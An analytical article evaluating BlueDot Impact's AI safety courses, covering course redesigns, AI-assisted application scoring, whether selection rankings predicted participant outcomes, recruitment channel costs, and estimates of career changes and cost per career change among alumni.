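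A five-day alignment course followed a week later, with 20 places for people who already had machine learning skills. Dewi Erwan called the format an experiment that BlueDot might not repeat, but BlueDot ran more rounds. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, the final round was due to start on 24 February 2025. The course took about 15 hours, required the introductory course or equivalent knowledge, and had no project. BlueDot scheduled four rounds of a writing course for March 2025. In *Writing Intensive*, BlueDot Impact promised that participants would publish an article in five days about something they had learned on an AI safety course.

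These courses resemble parts of the proposal, but BlueDot Impact gave other reasons for the larger redesign that followed. In 2025, BlueDot announced a new set of courses because it had concluded from OpenAI's o3 reasoning model that AI was advancing faster than its courses allowed for. It had then interviewed more than 50 experts about what to teach. The plan had three levels, starting with a two-hour introduction open to everyone.

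By 2026, the courses were divided much as Jones had sketched. BlueDot Impact's two-hour introduction, The Future of AI, is self-paced. BlueDot also recommends starting with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course with facilitated discussions, before taking its other courses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) So most of the shared introduction still involves a facilitator and a small group.

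Projects now have their own course, and graduates of BlueDot Impact's technical course have to apply separately. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants spend 25 hours on work such as extending a paper or improving research code, then publish the result. That is only slightly more than the 20 hours some people found too short in June 2024. But participants also have weekly check-ins with an AI safety expert who can help them debug their approach, which is closer to what the June participants wanted than comments on a proposal.

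## Selecting participants and measuring career effects

Jones could only measure the projects and attendance of people BlueDot had let in, so his figures depend partly on how it chose them.

### Scoring the applications

BlueDot's staff used to score every application by hand, usually from 1 to 5 on several measures. For the March round, they handed the scoring to an AI system. Jones reports that in a pilot it scored as accurately as people did, once BlueDot had defined the criteria clearly and adjusted the prompt. A person then looked at the scores and the application and ranked the applicant "strong no", "weak no", "neutral", "weak yes" or "strong yes". BlueDot usually accepted applicants with either yes and some of the neutrals.

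Staff rarely used the total score, which did not always match their opinion of an applicant. They preferred rules that combined particular scores.

Applicants could ask for a person to redo the scoring. Most accepted applicants BlueDot interviewed had assumed the whole process was automated and were surprised that a person was involved. Jones worried that AI scoring could shut out unusual people, so BlueDot flagged likely outliers for a closer look. He admits nobody had rigorously checked whether this worked.

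### Did the best applicants do better?

To test the selection, Jones had to decide what a good participant was. He called someone a strong participant if at least one of these was true:

- BlueDot had ranked their application "strong yes"
- they submitted a high-quality project
- their facilitator picked them out as especially promising in the end-of-course survey

He also called people "highly engaged" if they missed no more than one session. He then compared the "strong yes" applicants with everyone else on the course:

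| Outcome | "Strong yes" | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by a facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Highly engaged | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This is modest evidence because Jones made three comparisons. If the rankings were unrelated to the outcomes, there would still be roughly a 12% chance of at least one result this strong.

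Jones concluded that the rankings did not predict good projects or engagement. He suspected this was because the best applicants were often keener but also busier, and some skipped the project.

A simpler possible explanation is that the round was too small to show a difference. Jones doesn't give the group sizes, but a six-point gap with p = 0.04 implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. Adjusting for how common each outcome was gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −5 to +9 points for high-quality projects and −12 to +8 for engagement. So "strong yes" applicants may have been considerably better at projects, or slightly worse.

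The comparison also covers only people BlueDot accepted, so it tests whether the rankings could separate very good applicants from fairly good ones. This is harder than separating accepted applicants from rejected ones. A selection process can be good at deciding whom to reject and still look useless in this comparison.

Jones also found that "neutral" applicants made up 25% of the course but only 20% of the strong participants, and took this as a sign that the rankings had some predictive power. The 20% figure is no evidence of that, because a "strong yes" applicant automatically counts as a strong participant, even if they never turn up. Suppose the rankings had no predictive power, and 15% of every group did a high-quality project or got a recommendation. If 100 participants included 10 "strong yes", 65 "weak yes" and 25 "neutral", all 10 of the first group would count as strong, along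 with about 10 of the second and 4 of the third. Neutrals would then be about 16% of the strong participants, a bigger drop than Jones found, and the drop would be bigger still with more than 10 "strong yes" applicants.

### Career stage, country and writing

PhD students did best on projects, with 27% submitting a high-quality one. Postdocs and professors did worst, at 6%, which surprised Jones. He thought PhD students might have more flexible time and be doing similar work already.

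Professionals attended most reliably, averaging 7.6 sessions and missing 1.8 that they were scheduled for. Undergraduates attended 5.9 and missed 3.2, and they made far more than their share of the cohort-switching requests that staff had to handle by hand. The few high-school students BlueDot admitted attended only 4.5 sessions on average, even though BlueDot had tried to select them for commitment.

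For the next round, Jones planned to start prioritising PhD students, keep prioritising professionals, and give undergraduates lower priority. This makes sense if the aim is to keep cohorts full, since an absent participant spoils the session for others. The March data can't establish whether it also serves BlueDot's larger aim. An undergraduate who misses three sessions and then changes career plans may matter more to that aim than a professional who attends every session and goes back to the same job.

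Participants from richer countries were also more likely to be strong. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. Jones suggested that differences in education, money and internet connections might explain this. Fluency in English is another likely reason, since the judges graded projects partly on communication. Jones decided not to select by country because he thought doing so would be unfair and could increase inequality.

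The applications Jones reviewed from strong participants were all clearly written, so he planned to use writing quality to decide borderline cases. He concedes that this is partly circular, because clear communication was one of the criteria for a high-quality project. A better reason to select for clear writing is that employers in the field want it.

### The people BlueDot turned down

Jones looked up a few rejected applicants to see what they were doing now. Some had entered AI safety or were seriously trying to, and he thought BlueDot should probably have accepted them. This was only a spot-check, and he doesn't say how many people he looked up, so we can't tell from it how often BlueDot wrongly rejected applicants.

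These mistakes matter a lot if BlueDot wants every good applicant to get a place, but much less if it only wants everyone on the course to be good. BlueDot had debated internally which of these it wanted. In practice, the number of facilitators usually determined how many people got in.

In early 2025, an organiser of local groups argued on a forum that BlueDot's rejections leave room for other courses. The organiser was answering people who discouraged new local courses by saying "just send people to BlueDot". BlueDot was then accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and it was likely to miss more good people as applications grew. BlueDot co-founder Dewi Erwan agreed with much of the argument and said the field needed more teams.

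Jones had told the organiser that he, too, had met rejected applicants who excited him, and that many of them weren't good at written applications. This is a reason to be cautious about his plan to give writing more weight, which could help BlueDot choose people who communicate well but would probably also turn away more applicants like these. Some of the rejected applicants he had met did eventually get in, on their third or fourth application.

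### Where participants came from

Jones found that 60% of the people BlueDot accepted in March, and about 51% of all applicants, came through a recommendation. The effective altruism community accounted for 20% of those accepted, and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours for another 15%. Search engines accounted for 8%.

The sources differed a great deal in how many applicants BlueDot accepted and how those people did:

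| Source | Accepted | Dropped out | High-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning | 63% | not reported | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | not reported | 16% |
| Rational Animations, a YouTube channel | 15% | 9% | some |
| Search engines | not reported | 7% | not reported |
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | 33% | none |
| All participants | not reported | 17% | 12–14% |

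Jones thought LessWrong users did well because many already did small research projects and wrote them up. They were also more likely to share BlueDot's view of AI safety, which may have helped them get accepted.

No strong participants came from paid advertising, but Jones points out that few people had come that way. If there were 15, for example, and they were as good as everyone else, there would still be about a 12% chance that none would submit a high-quality project. The low acceptance rate is better evidence that the adverts were reaching the wrong people, since it covers everyone who applied through them.

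For the June round, BlueDot replaced its adverts and tried more platforms. Jones reports these costs:

| Platform | Per click | Per application | Per accepted application |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | none accepted |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | none accepted |
| DEV Community | £9.73 | no applications | none accepted |

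Cheaper clicks were worse value because fewer of them led to applications. BlueDot got an application from about one in 45 LinkedIn clicks, compared with one in 700 from Twitter and one in 9,000 from Reddit. Judging by the LinkedIn costs, it also accepted about a third of those applicants, up from 14% in March. Jones does not report how the people accepted through the adverts did on the course, so the improvement in recruiting may not extend to projects or careers.

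These figures might still understate the value of advertising. People who come from LessWrong or 80,000 Hours have often already considered working on AI safety, and may well end up doing so without BlueDot. Someone who first hears of the subject from a LinkedIn advert is less likely to finish the course, but if they do change career, the change is more plausibly due to BlueDot.

### What the 2022 participants did next

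The best evidence on careers is Erwan's May 2024 follow-up of the people who took the alignment course in 2022, when he and Jamie Bernardi ran it at EA Cambridge. They accepted 342 of 450 applicants, so selection was much looser than in 2024.

Erwan first used CVs, LinkedIn profiles and the career plans in people's applications to work out who was already in the field, and counted 18 people, or 5%. To find out what everyone was doing two years later, BlueDot searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and other writing, and surveyed the alumni in January 2024. It counted 123 people, or 36%, working roughly full-time on AI safety.

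A strength of this method is that it counts everyone accepted, including those who dropped out. Searching online also finds people who ignore surveys, though it misses those who keep their work private. BlueDot had to judge for itself which jobs counted as AI safety, and Erwan doesn't say how many people answered the survey.

He divided the 105 additional people into two groups:

- 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they planned to do something else or had no career plan
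- 85 already wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans, and Erwan says the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better

In the main text, Erwan says that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion he credits the course with all 20. The first claim is easier to defend because all 20 had enough interest in AI safety to apply to an eight-week course on it, and having no career plan is different from planning to work in another field.

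### The cost per career change

Erwan puts the cost of the 2022 course at £440 per student. For 342 students, that is about £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers. If only the group of 20 is credited to the course, the cost is £7,500 each. If "most of the 20" means as few as 11, the cost is £13,700 each.

None of these is a firm cost per career change, because nobody knows how many of the 105 would have entered the field anyway. Of the 324 people who were not already working on AI safety, 32% were doing so two years later. If a share *b* of similar people would have done the same without the course, then

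cost per additional person = £150,480 / (105 − 324*b*).

The answer depends heavily on *b*:

| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional people | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | £2,100 |
| 25% | 24 | £6,300 |
| 30% | 8 | £19,300 |

*b* was probably well above zero. Most of the newcomers already wanted to enter the field. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and interest in AI safety and the number of jobs both grew over the next year. Many people also went on to fellowships or other training, which cost money and may deserve some of the credit. Alumni who say in a survey that a course changed their career are guessing from memory what they would have done otherwise, and they are answering the people who gave them the course for free.

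These figures also leave out the value of getting people into the field sooner. If the course helped the 85 start six months earlier on average, it added more than 40 years of work. That would be a good return on £150,000, but Erwan does not estimate how much time anyone saved.

Erwan argues that BlueDot's later courses should have a larger effect because the teaching is better and there are more jobs. Better teaching may well help, but more jobs could also make it easier to enter the field without a course.

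### Finding a comparison group

In *How educational courses help build fields* (2024), Bernardi writes that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject, so its organisers will never know what participants would have done without it. That is true of any one person, but BlueDot could get a reasonable estimate for a group by following similar people who didn't take the course.

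In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters proposes measuring career effects by comparing participants with rejected applicants. She audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison group. She suggests using application scores to identify people who narrowly got in or narrowly missed out, then comparing their public careers 18 months later. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference in careers would probably come from the programme.

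BlueDot is well placed to try this. Many fellowships take only a few dozen people at a time, while BlueDot had more than a thousand applications for one round, and it accepted some "neutral" applicants and rejected others. It would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who enter the field, and it could reach that number over several rounds.

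The comparison would be imperfect because a person decided which neutrals got in, and the accepted ones may have been better in ways the ranking doesn't record. Some rejected applicants also got in later, and others could read the curriculum online or take a local course based on it. BlueDot would therefore be measuring what its course places and facilitators add to free materials, which would understate the value of the curriculum.

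Commenters on Thomas-Walters's proposal raised the more basic objection that comparing borderline applicants misses the few outstanding people who may account for most of a programme's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. BlueDot could still use the study to decide whether to offer more places, but not to estimate the value of the whole course.

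She also asks whether someone equally good would have filled the job anyway, which no comparison of applicants can show. If so, the course changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field.

Some evidence points the other way. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, writes that its surveys suggest earlier programmes had large effects on people now in the field. But the surveys cover many programmes and don't show how much BlueDot contributed. Coefficient Giving also has a stake in the answer, because under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it had given BlueDot $10 million by 2025, according to *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, a BlueDot job advert.

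### What BlueDot says about careers now

According to the same advert, around 1,000 of the more than 5,000 people trained are in "high-impact jobs". By late 2026, BlueDot Impact said on its homepage that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. It gives no method for the figure and doesn't say which roles count or how many graduates it checked.

The 25% figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. Its homepage lists more than 10,000 alumni, a quarter of whom would be more than 2,500 people. BlueDot estimates in *Startup studio*, which seems to date from late 2025, that only about 2,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI safety. On its technical course page, BlueDot says that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well.

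Different definitions could explain some of this. "Impactful roles" may include jobs in biosecurity or general AI policy, and "graduates" may exclude people who dropped out. The field has also grown since 2025. Even so, Erwan's older figure of 36% is more useful because he explains whom he counted and how.

BlueDot may have better data than it publishes. Jones mentioned "operation priority paths" in October 2024 and called it a story for another article, but BlueDot does not appear to have published one. Funders may also have unpublished findings. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS research fellowship, commented on Thomas-Walters's audit that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without releasing the results. He said he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.
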